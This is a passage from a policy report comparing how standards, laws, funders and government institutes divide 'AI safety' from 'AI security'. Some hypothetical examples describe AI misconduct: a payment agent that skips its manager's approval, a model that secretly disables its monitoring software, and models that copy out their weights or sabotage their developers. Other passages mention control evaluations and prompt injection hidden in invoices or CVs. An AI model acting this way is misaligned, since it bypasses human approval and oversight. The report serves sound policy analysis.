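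Much of that advice comes from SC 27, which published ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026) on 14 October 2026. The document helps organisations understand, detect and reduce threats specific to AI. According to the abstract in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, these threats include data poisoning and model theft, and ordinary cybersecurity remains essential. The subcommittee's earlier AI document, ISO/IEC's *Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases* (2023), covers assessing particular uses of AI.

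If a fraudster plants instructions for the payment agent in an invoice, the company can look to ISO/IEC 27090 for help. It is much less clear that the standard applies if the agent bypasses its manager because its training rewarded speed, since no fraudster is involved.

### Functional safety and the intruder

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the new edition.

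The new edition requires engineers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards, but for security requirements the IEC refers them to IEC 62443, a series on industrial systems, and to the ISO/IEC 27000 family. A longer draft of the scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, calls protective measures "essential" wherever a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable risk. It also says the standard doesn't cover the precautions that might keep unauthorised people out.

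At a chemical plant where a computer closes a valve if the pressure gets too high, the safety engineer has to ask whether an intruder could disable the computer. If so, that is a hazard, but she needs a different standard, and probably a different engineer, to deal with the intruder. This division of labour is sensible if the plant employs both engineers and they talk to each other, but if it employs only her, the hazard may be recorded with nobody able to remove it.

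The draft also sorts AI software into three classes, taken from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs extra requirements, which the forthcoming ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply. For class III, engineers don't yet know a set of methods that would be sufficient, and the draft scope of IEC 61508 offers no route for such software. A large language model would probably belong in class III, so the draft would be little help to a chemical company that wanted one to control the valve.

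The 2024 report gives a good idea of how much this literature covers attackers. About one of its more than 60 pages deals with malicious inputs, and a short passage elsewhere covers protecting data and model parameters. A safety engineer may learn from this that the problem exists, but won't become an expert on it.

### "Safe" and "secure and resilient" at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics. A safe system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Security concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability. Resilience means withstanding unexpected events or changes, so "secure and resilient"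 also covers some problems that don't involve an attacker.

NIST also refers readers to different guidance for safety and security. Qi and colleagues point out that the framework recommends drawing lessons from established sectors such as transport and healthcare for AI safety, and using NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for security. Zhao summarises the activities in the Cybersecurity Framework as identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering.

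This arrangement makes sense because hospitals and airlines have learned things about accidents that NIST doesn't need to write out again. But suppose a hospital uses AI to recommend drug doses. Its safety staff study how doctors might misread a recommendation, and its security staff protect the patient records. An intruder who adds 30 kilograms to a child's recorded weight could cause an overdose. The security staff might treat the weight as one field among thousands, and the safety staff might assume it is correct, so somebody has to tell the security staff that changing this field can kill a patient.

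NIST's framework covers safety and security in one document, so a manager who reads all of it will at least see that she needs both. But it gives separate references for each, which makes it easy to assign them to different departments.

### One article and one chapter in European law

European lawmakers have gone further in combining the subjects. Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

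The article covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. The robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. The cybersecurity paragraph covers attempts by unauthorised people to exploit vulnerabilities, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The robustness paragraph would apply if the hiring software crashed on a long CV, and the cybersecurity paragraph would apply if an applicant hid instructions to the software in white text on a white page.

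Article 15 mostly doesn't apply to the car in the earlier example. The EU has separate approval rules for vehicles. The Act leaves those rules in place, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to them. A car maker therefore can't rely on Article 15 to bring its three standards together.

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come under different provisions of the Act. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps their developers show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A company that signs the chapter agrees to write one framework covering both subjects and to submit one report on each model.

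The chapter contains separate commitments for safety and security measures, but they overlap. Safety measures must withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Security measures must protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out or commit sabotage. The security commitments therefore cover misaligned models, which fit neither tradition well, even when no human attacker is involved.

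### Does joint text lead to joint work?

The EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in a single article, but the standards planned to support it treat cybersecurity separately. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, for standards on ten subjects, and listed accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three of them. Before any company had to comply with the article, the organisations' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, planned one standard for accuracy and robustness and another for cybersecurity, which had its own working group.

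The standards could still fit together well. The work needs different specialists, and a single large standard might be harder to use than two good ones that refer to each other. But a company that meets both will still have to work out for itself where they conflict, as a door designer does with fire safety and burglary protection.

In October 2019, SC 42 set up a temporary group to collaborate with SC 27, the security subcommittee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). It renewed a group of this kind at five consecutive meetings between April 2021 and April 2023. As of November 2024, its list of officers showed joint working groups with several other committees, on subjects such as software testing and health, but none with SC 27.

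SC 42 went further with the functional safety subcommittee, approving a joint working group in April 2023. The group is writing ISO/IEC TS 22440 in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on the examples closed in April 2026, and the same draft appears in both subcommittees' work programmes, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* in one and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* in the other. Neither subcommittee can finish its own version and leave the other to adapt.

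The joint draft brings AI specialists together with safety engineers but gives security a minor role. BSI says the draft includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* assigns the first part to Germany's national committee for functional safety.

Most cooperation between committees is weaker than this and happens through liaisons, which give one committee access to another's documents. ISO lists SC 27 and SC 42 as having access to each other's documents. It lists SC 65A, the functional safety subcommittee, as having access to SC 42's documents, but lists no access in the other direction. Experts with access can spot contradictions in another committee's draft if they have time to read it. SC 42 alone has dozens of liaisons, so many drafts probably get little outside attention.

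The most direct attempt to connect safety and security comes from the IEC's committee on industrial automation, TC 65, the parent of SC 65A. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, which gives the personal view of the committee's secretary, Rudy Belliardi (2026), describes one group on industrial security, others on functional safety, and another writing a framework to link the two. That framework, IEC TS 63069, was still in progress in May 2026, and Belliardi calls it "a challenge by itself".

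The definitions help to explain why. In the IEC 61508 series, safety is about harm to people, whether direct or through damage to property or the environment. In the draft of IEC 62443-1-1, security includes freedom from *accidental* change, destruction or loss, as well as from unauthorised access. An operator who deletes a control program by mistake has therefore caused a security problem. If the deletion also disables the emergency valve, the event falls within both groups' work. Each discipline also has its own levels for deciding how much protection is enough, so engineers can't simply derive a security level from a safety level.

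Belliardi thinks AI makes safety and security standards harder to connect. Conventional safety and security both depend on engineers being able to reproduce incidents and repair parts. An AI agent may behave differently the next time, and its developers may have to retrain the whole model to change one behavior. He also considers security standards for AI-heavy factories more urgent than the safety standards and further behind. If he is right, the engineers writing the linking framework have to connect a fairly mature set of safety rules to security rules that are still incomplete.

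The Code of Practice may be more likely to produce joint work, because a company that signs it has to write the joint document itself. If the company's safety team relies on a filter and its security team can't rule out theft of the weights, both statements belong in the same report. The two teams could still write their halves separately. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for these models, could make that difficult by asking whether the safety argument would still hold if the weights were stolen.

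## Who funds work under each word, and what do their calls leave out?

A researcher who wants a grant usually answers a call for proposals, in which a funder states what it will pay for, how much it will pay, and what it expects in return. Many funders also list what they won't pay for. No funder has the money or the experts to cover everything, and excluding work does no harm if somebody else pays for it.

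### One stop sign, two American agencies

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million over two years for research on safe systems that use machine learning. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, which had supported the 2021 workshop on security and safety, and a related foundation, Good Ventures. Teams could ask for up to $1.5 million. NSF's call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), invites work on extreme events, unfamiliar surroundings, human error and systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. One sentence excludes research on securing these systems against adversaries as "not in scope".

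The US military's research agency, DARPA, already had a programme on that subject, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). At its launch, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car reads it as a 45 mph speed limit. A person would still recognise the sign, but the car would accelerate past it. Existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack, and planned to test them in realistic scenarios (DARPA, *GARD*). DARPA called the problem an "acute safety challenge", although the programme was entirely about attackers.

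Two projects show how researchers described similar problems to the two agencies. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, part of the NSF programme, aims to judge whether a vehicle will avoid hazards such as collisions with cyclists and pedestrians in an uncertain environment. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led a four-year GARD project, which they described as an effort to improve cybersecurity defences. If a car makes a mistake because half of a stop sign is covered, the mistake belongs to the first project when the covering is mud and to the second when it is a prankster's stickers.

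The exclusion looks reasonable, since GARD was four years old when NSF published its call. But NSF also required applicants to identify the assumptions about the environment that their system's safety depended on. A team could assume that nobody tampers with road signs or software, and still do excellent work on hazards such as mud. The GARD teams were developing their own defences and had no particular reason to check that assumption.

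NSF would count the programme a success if developers could go beyond good test scores by explaining informally why a system was safe in unpredictable surroundings and supporting that explanation with rigorous evidence. This is very close to a safety case, though NSF didn't use the term. Teams that wanted more than $800,000 also had to experiment on a real system.

NSF announced $10.9 million in awards and has since archived the call, whose last deadline was in January 2024. DARPA released GARD's testing software and data to outside researchers (DARPA, 2021), and both are still available. DARPA gives no total cost for GARD, so the two budgets can't be compared.

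### What the largest private funder prefers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in a mid-2026 table in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The table lists its AI safety grants as $400 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026, but many of the table's figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice.

Open Philanthropy's main recent call for technical research, *Request for Proposals* (2025), offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The funder was particularly worried that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. Its accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), distinguishes safety from security by intent in the section on jailbreaks. Open Philanthropy was more interested in what goes wrong when nobody is trying to make a model misbehave (safety) than in whether an adversary can make it misbehave (security),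 but applicants could still propose work on attacks.

The same section also rules out many accidents. Proposals had to concern "competent" violations, in which a model effectively pursues an undesirable goal, rather than cases where it merely hallucinates or misunderstands. Open Philanthropy expected such mistakes to become rarer as developers made their models more capable. Of the three ways the payment agent could lose money, Open Philanthropy would therefore have been most interested in the agent that bypasses its manager. The fraudster would have been a lower priority, and the misread decimal point would have been ineligible.

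Open Philanthropy borrowed methods from security. Among the subjects it favoured was the control evaluation, in which a red team makes an AI try to sabotage its developers, while a blue team tries to get useful work out of the AI and catch any sabotage. It acknowledged that these tests are also relevant to prompt injection and poisoned data, but said it was most interested in misalignment, especially cases that standard security measures couldn't solve. A security researcher could do this work well, but would have to treat the model as the adversary.

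Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of this philanthropy depends on two stock-market listings. If so, the budget for finding faults in AI systems could rise and fall with the market value of the companies that build them.

### Alignment in the language of security

Britain's AI Security Institute funds work under both "safety" and "security". Its first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on how AI might disrupt systems such as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports a budget of £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on subjects including cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards. According to the institute's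 *Grants*, applicants may also propose other topics in safe and secure AI.

The institute's parent ministry, DSIT, said the Challenge Fund was for researchers with "clear, tangible security solutions". That wording favours researchers who have a new defence over those who suspect that existing defences don't work and want to spend a year testing them.

The AI Security Institute's largest scheme, the Alignment Project, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of up to £1 million. The first question in the institute's *Our priority research areas* is how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if they try to. The second is how to design systems that don't try. Open Philanthropy wanted research on much the same problem, but described it as AI with goals that conflict with those of its developers and users. A team studying whether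 a model can evade its monitors could probably have proposed the same experiment to both funders by introducing it differently in each application.

A project can be in scope and still not get a grant. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications and announced grants for 60, or about one in 13. The scheme is now closed, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar one is unlikely in 2026.

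### How a safety programme turned to cybersecurity

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that backs ambitious research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally wanted to show that AI could run important physical systems with "quantitative safety guarantees". One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

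ARIA then cancelled one part of the programme and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though existing projects could finish. *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected. ARIA had also hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but now considers that hope mistaken. It chose cybersecurity as the area that most urgently needed guaranteed tools.

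The resulting call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million. Between three and six blue teams will each receive about £2.5–3.5 million to build secure software, and an independent red team will try to break it. The blue teams must provide machine-checked proofs. Each team writes a specification of what its software may do, then proves mathematically that the code never does anything else. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI found it.

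Such proofs used to be extremely slow to write. ARIA's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA is betting that AI can make such proofs practical for much larger systems. It plans eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks and one for deciding what to try next.

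ARIA is therefore using an assurance method to solve a security problem, in a programme that began with safety. Its exclusions differ in kind from NSF's. It limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a computer. That leaves out social engineering (tricking people), badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use revealing a secret. For example, a proof that no sequence of data can get an intruder past a server's login program won't help if an administrator tells a convincing caller the password.

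ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks the call doesn't cover. ARIA says these need other defences. The exclusion is probably harmless, since companies have long trained employees to recognise fraudulent emails.

The abandoned work on physical systems is a greater loss. The AI Security Institute's systemic grants also cover energy grids, but their stated aims are to understand and manage risks across society. A study of how a blackout spreads is useful, but it can't replace a proof that the AI balancing the grid will stay within safe limits.

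### Money for assurance and defence

Britain has one fund with "assurance" in its name, an £11 million scheme for research, pilot projects and prototypes, particularly new ways to assess highly capable AI (OECD, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, 2026). In September 2025 the government said applications would open in the spring, according to MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025). The fund is meant to work alongside the AI Security Institute, which already deals with security risks from advanced AI.

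That arrangement depends on somebody connecting the two. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the role they propose for the institute would go beyond its remit as a security research body and need a political decision. They also argue that no other public body is better placed to take on the role.

Other public money for trustworthy AI is harder to classify. In *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*, UKRI, which oversees Britain's research councils, describes projects on customer service chatbots, transport and medical imaging. It wanted to increase trust in these products and speed up their use. An engineer would count only part of that as assurance. The UK government had earlier announced a competition to apply assurance techniques to bias and discrimination, with no mention of attackers.

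Defence funding is also hard to compare. Henry Royce Institute's *New Innovate UK opportunities to build the UK's next wave of Frontier* describes a 2026 call worth up to £2.5 million across four themes, including "Secure AI for defence and national security", but gives no separate amount for that theme. Companies also pay for their own security work, but there is no public total to compare with the grants.

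A fund's name can be a poor guide to what it supports. The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* invites research on AI systems used in cybersecurity. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. The first idea it lists is to improve models' defensive skills, such as finding and patching vulnerabilities, more than their offensive ones.

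Adding these sums into totals for safety, security and assurance would be misleading. Open Philanthropy was a partner in NSF's programme, and ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's backers, so a total could count the same money twice. The amounts also cover different periods and include both credits and cash.

### Do the exclusions leave gaps?

One way to check is to ask which programmes would have welcomed research on each of the payment agent's three failures. The answers below are interpretations of the calls, not decisions by the funders.

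| Programme | The agent misreads a decimal point | A fraudster tricks the agent | The agent bypasses its manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's 2023 call | Yes | No | Yes |
| DARPA's GARD | No | Yes, in principle | No |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | No | Low priority | Yes, a favourite subject |
| Challenge Fund | Possibly | Yes | Probably |
| Alignment Project | No | No | Yes |

Each failure has at least one funder despite the exclusions. However, the programmes ran at different times, and NSF's call, which most clearly invited work on ordinary mistakes, closed almost three years ago. That gap may not matter much when a company loses its own money, since it has good reason to fix the agent. It matters more when the agent harms someone else, such as a patient who gets the wrong dose.

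Failures that combine an attack with the agent's own flaw are a more likely gap. For example, a fraudster might mark an invoice "urgent" because he knows that the agent tends to skip approval when a request is urgent. A team studying both the trick and the tendency would have had to leave the fraudster out of its NSF proposal, and would have had a weaker case with Open Philanthropy. The rules could have discouraged such work, but to show that they did, one would need to know which proposals researchers never wrote or funders rejected, and funders rarely publish rejected proposals.

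In September 2026, Coefficient Giving invited people to start new organisations, saying there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" (Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*). It doesn't attribute these gaps to the wording of funding calls, and a shortage of capable founders could explain them too.

ARIA's call suggests a way round the problem, because it specifies the kind of result more precisely than the cause of the failure. A blue team could build a payment gate and prove that no payment above £5,000 leaves without a valid approval from the manager. The gate would stop the mistaken £10,000 payment, the payment on the fraudster's large invoice and the payment made by the agent in a hurry, and the team wouldn't need to decide which was a safety problem. It would not stop payment of a false invoice that the manager approves because it looks genuine.

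## What changed when governments replaced "safety" with "security"?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If the words shape what people study, the work of both institutes should have changed along with their names.

Both countries changed government between opening their institutes in November 2023 and renaming them. Conservative ministers founded the British institute and Labour ministers renamed it, while the American institute began under President Biden and was renamed under President Trump. The new leaders might have changed the institutes' work even if they had kept the names, so comparing each institute before and after can show how much changed, but not whether the new names caused it.

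### The British institute's first remit

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, gives the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" as AI improves quickly and unpredictably. It puts both safety and security in scope, so security was part of the job from the start. The institute would begin by testing advanced models in four areas:

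- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help somebody commit cybercrime, acquire a weapon or run a disinformation campaign.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination and harm to democracy.
- **System safety and security:** whether determined people could get past a model's safeguards or exploit poorly protected weights.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

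The government also limited the AI Safety Institute's role. The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. In an early progress report, it said it had taken on 23 technical researchers and that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts.

### What Britain dropped, added and kept

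Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

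The press release does not mention loss of control, but Kyle did in a speech the same day. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Ten days later, in a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) repeated a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". Anyone who read only the press release could reasonably have concluded that the institute now cared only about criminals and hostile states.

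| | AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI |
| Misuse | Cybercrime, weapons, disinformation | Cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| Bias and discrimination | Among the subjects for testing | Outside its focus |
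| Loss of control | One of four areas for testing | Still on the agenda, along with research on alignment |
| Research staff | 23 technical researchers at an early stage, with a director for societal impacts | More than 100 technical staff by late 2026, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Examples of published work | Principles for an international scientific report on AI safety | Studies of AI persuasion and of the hacking abilities of openly available models |

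Alignment research continued, and the AI Security Institute's largest grant scheme funds it. The institute lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" on its website as the solutions it is working on. In October 2025, a minister named "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

Some work on societal impacts also continued after the institute changed its name. It ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published the results in *Science*. The founding paper had listed persuasion under both societal impacts and dual-use capabilities, because a model that changes people's minds is useful to propagandists. That use gives persuasion a more obvious link to national security than bias has.

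Kyle told the committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. So the government hadn't abandoned the subject, but a competition that funds ways to reduce bias does not replace testing a powerful model before millions of people use it. Kyle didn't assign that testing to anyone else in his letter.

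### A larger change in Washington

The American institute was part of NIST, the standards agency, and its early job was to establish tests and standards for AI, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the institute's successor, uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

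The new centre would write security guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and test AI for risks to national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries, serve as the industry's main contact in government, and oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome. The last two tasks have little to do with safety or security as engineers use those words.

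Suppose a new American model has three faults. It helps users make a nerve agent, it rates loan applicants lower if they have foreign-sounding names, and it secretly switches off the software that monitors it. The British institute's 2023 plans cover all three. Its 2025 remit covers the first and third. The first is the only one the American statement clearly covers, though the words "such as" leave room for other risks. If the model were Chinese, the third might also be covered, because the American centre was to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems.

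Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) said the institute's core mission continued, and credited support from both parties. MacKenzie has a point about the testing, since the centre stayed inside NIST and was still supposed to evaluate the safety of AI systems, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports. But Carvao's description fits the published list of tasks better, because the institute's role now included advocating for the industry whose risks it studied.

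### Canada and the international network

Canada kept "safety" in the name of its AI Safety Institute, but its partnership with Britain now uses "security". The two countries signed a "Science of AI Safety Partnership" in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026 as an "AI security partnership", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The agreement treats the Canadian and British institutes as natural partners, and under it the Canadian institute will share information about frontier AI and help develop technical standards.

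The international network of these institutes now uses neither word in its name. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which announced "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In December 2025 the same ten members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the need for testing to keep pace with AI.

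The network was still using this name when it met in Seoul in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers on testing that three members wrote for the meeting. Singapore's AI Safety Institute discussed how to test a whole system as well as the model inside it. The Canadian institute considered what evaluators should publish and what they should keep secret. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security wrote about what to test first when time and money are short. A reader could not tell from the subjects which institute wrote which paper.

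This supports only limited conclusions, because institutes with different priorities are most likely to agree on measurement. An institute that studies bias and one that studies bioweapons both need to know how many times to run a test, but they may still disagree about which test to run.

### Did the agenda narrow?

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day Britain announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The paper argues that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator. The group compared this to checking a pilot's identity but not whether the airplane is safe. It worried about AI that malfunctions in an electricity grid, a financial market or a war without anyone intending harm.

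This criticism was right about the press release but wrong about loss of control, which stayed on the agenda. It is more persuasive about ordinary mistakes, such as an AI that misjudges the demand for electricity and causes a blackout. The institute's later lists of risks don't single out such mistakes, but neither did the four areas in the founding paper, so this gap predates the new name. The institute does give grants for research on AI in energy grids and hospitals.

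The clearest loss is work on bias. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* complained that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias, and said people still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Fearnley and Habli had used the institute's interest in discrimination as an example of how the meaning of "safety" had widened. In that respect, the renaming brought the institute closer to the engineers' meaning of safety.

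The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) raises a different objection, interpreting the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and warning that these models have their own security weaknesses. An institute that helps the armed forces understand AI could find it harder to tell them not to use it. But it could hardly judge whether a model helps people make chemical weapons without consulting chemical weapons experts, many of whom work in defence.

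### Did the new name protect the work?

By early 2025, "safety" had become a partisan word. Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance put pro-growth policies ahead of safety regulation. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, feared that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, as had happened in arguments about social media. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, he pointed out that AI safety also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

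A government that wanted to protect an institute from this argument might well do what Britain did, which was to drop the most contested subjects, call the rest national security, and let the scientists carry on. Kyle came close to saying so in Munich, where he stressed that the institute's staff were not politicians and did not decide what counted as bias. Work on loss of control may have benefited most, since a sceptical minister who thought it sounded like science fiction when it was called safety could see it as dealing with a threat to the country when it was called security.

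The British institute kept its alignment research after the name change and now has more than four times as many technical staff as in its early days. The new name may not be the reason, since interest in AI grew enormously over the same period and the institute had planned to expand before the change. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes also survived with "safety" in their names, although they didn't face the same politics.

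The American case is weaker evidence that the name "security" protected testing. Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", so that word also drew suspicion. A year later, the administration became more interested in testing for reasons unrelated to the name. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety test the AI models that federal, state and local governments use. Axios links this interest to the security concerns that followed Anthropic's Mythos model. In June President Trump signed an order for reviews of new models, which Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* calls "nominally voluntary". Officials' alarm about a model seems to have increased support for testing more than the less controversial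 name did.

### Did anything change at all?

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both had reason to reassure people, but the institute's record largely supports them, since it studied weapons, hacking, safeguards and loss of control under both names. Kyle's promise was still not quite accurate, because he created a team and ruled out a subject in the same announcement.

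Sestito gave a bleaker version of this view, telling Axios that everything done up to then had been "largely ineffective anyway". If he is right, the institute's name hardly matters. But an institute that only advises can still affect what officials and companies know, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Ruling out bias tests therefore means losing information that someone might have used.

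### Seventeen days without new models

The access dispute of 2026 tested how much protection the new name offered. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations.

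A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This reasoning is coherent if a model is very good at finding weaknesses in software. If it finds a flaw in a program that American hospitals use, every additional group with access to the model could also find the flaw, or leak the details, before the hospitals have repaired it. For safety, however, a second team of testers is an advantage, because it may notice something the first team missed.

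Qi and colleagues had described a similar problem in nuclear cooperation, where the United States found it easier to share safety technology than security technology. The reports give no evidence that the British institute's name influenced the White House. But when governments treat testing as a security matter, even a close ally may have to wait.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on "international AI safety efforts" and says the models will go to Britain for "safety testing". The institute had been a security institute for 20 months by then, but journalists still used "safety" to describe its work. Its access remained voluntary.

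### An order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, during those 17 days, the White House issued an executive order that tells federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but leaves the legal definition unchanged, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

This changes little except the label. An agency that had to assess a piece of AI software on 28 September still had to assess it two days later. The new label will probably cause confusion, because Bostrom and others had used "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than any human. Under the new usage, an American official who asks for research on the safety of Super Intelligence might be asking about the survival of humanity or about mail-sorting software. Researchers who worry about human survival would need another new term for it, as they did when "AI safety" came to include car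 crashes.

### Loss of control enters a cybersecurity bill

The British government announced its own plans on 12 October, a day after Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that ministers would push for tougher security and international regulation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks as well as attacks that use AI. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that the changes include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses. The institute would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to contain AI agents that cause trouble. It had resumed testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

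Loss of control was once mainly a subject for people who worried about superintelligence, and it may now enter British law through a bill about cyberattacks. This is the best evidence that "security" can help a concern that began under "safety". Cybersecurity also has resources that alignment researchers lack, such as emergency teams and experience handling reports from companies.

Whether the reporting requirement works will depend on its definitions. Carla Baker, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said much would depend on which organisations must report, which AI counts as "frontier", and what counts as an incident. If an incident requires unauthorised access, a company might not have to report a payment agent that bypasses its manager, because the agent had permission to use the bank account. A definition based on the agent's behaviour would cover this case. Officials used to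 dealing with intruders could easily choose the narrower definition without meaning to exclude such cases.

### A job outside the remit

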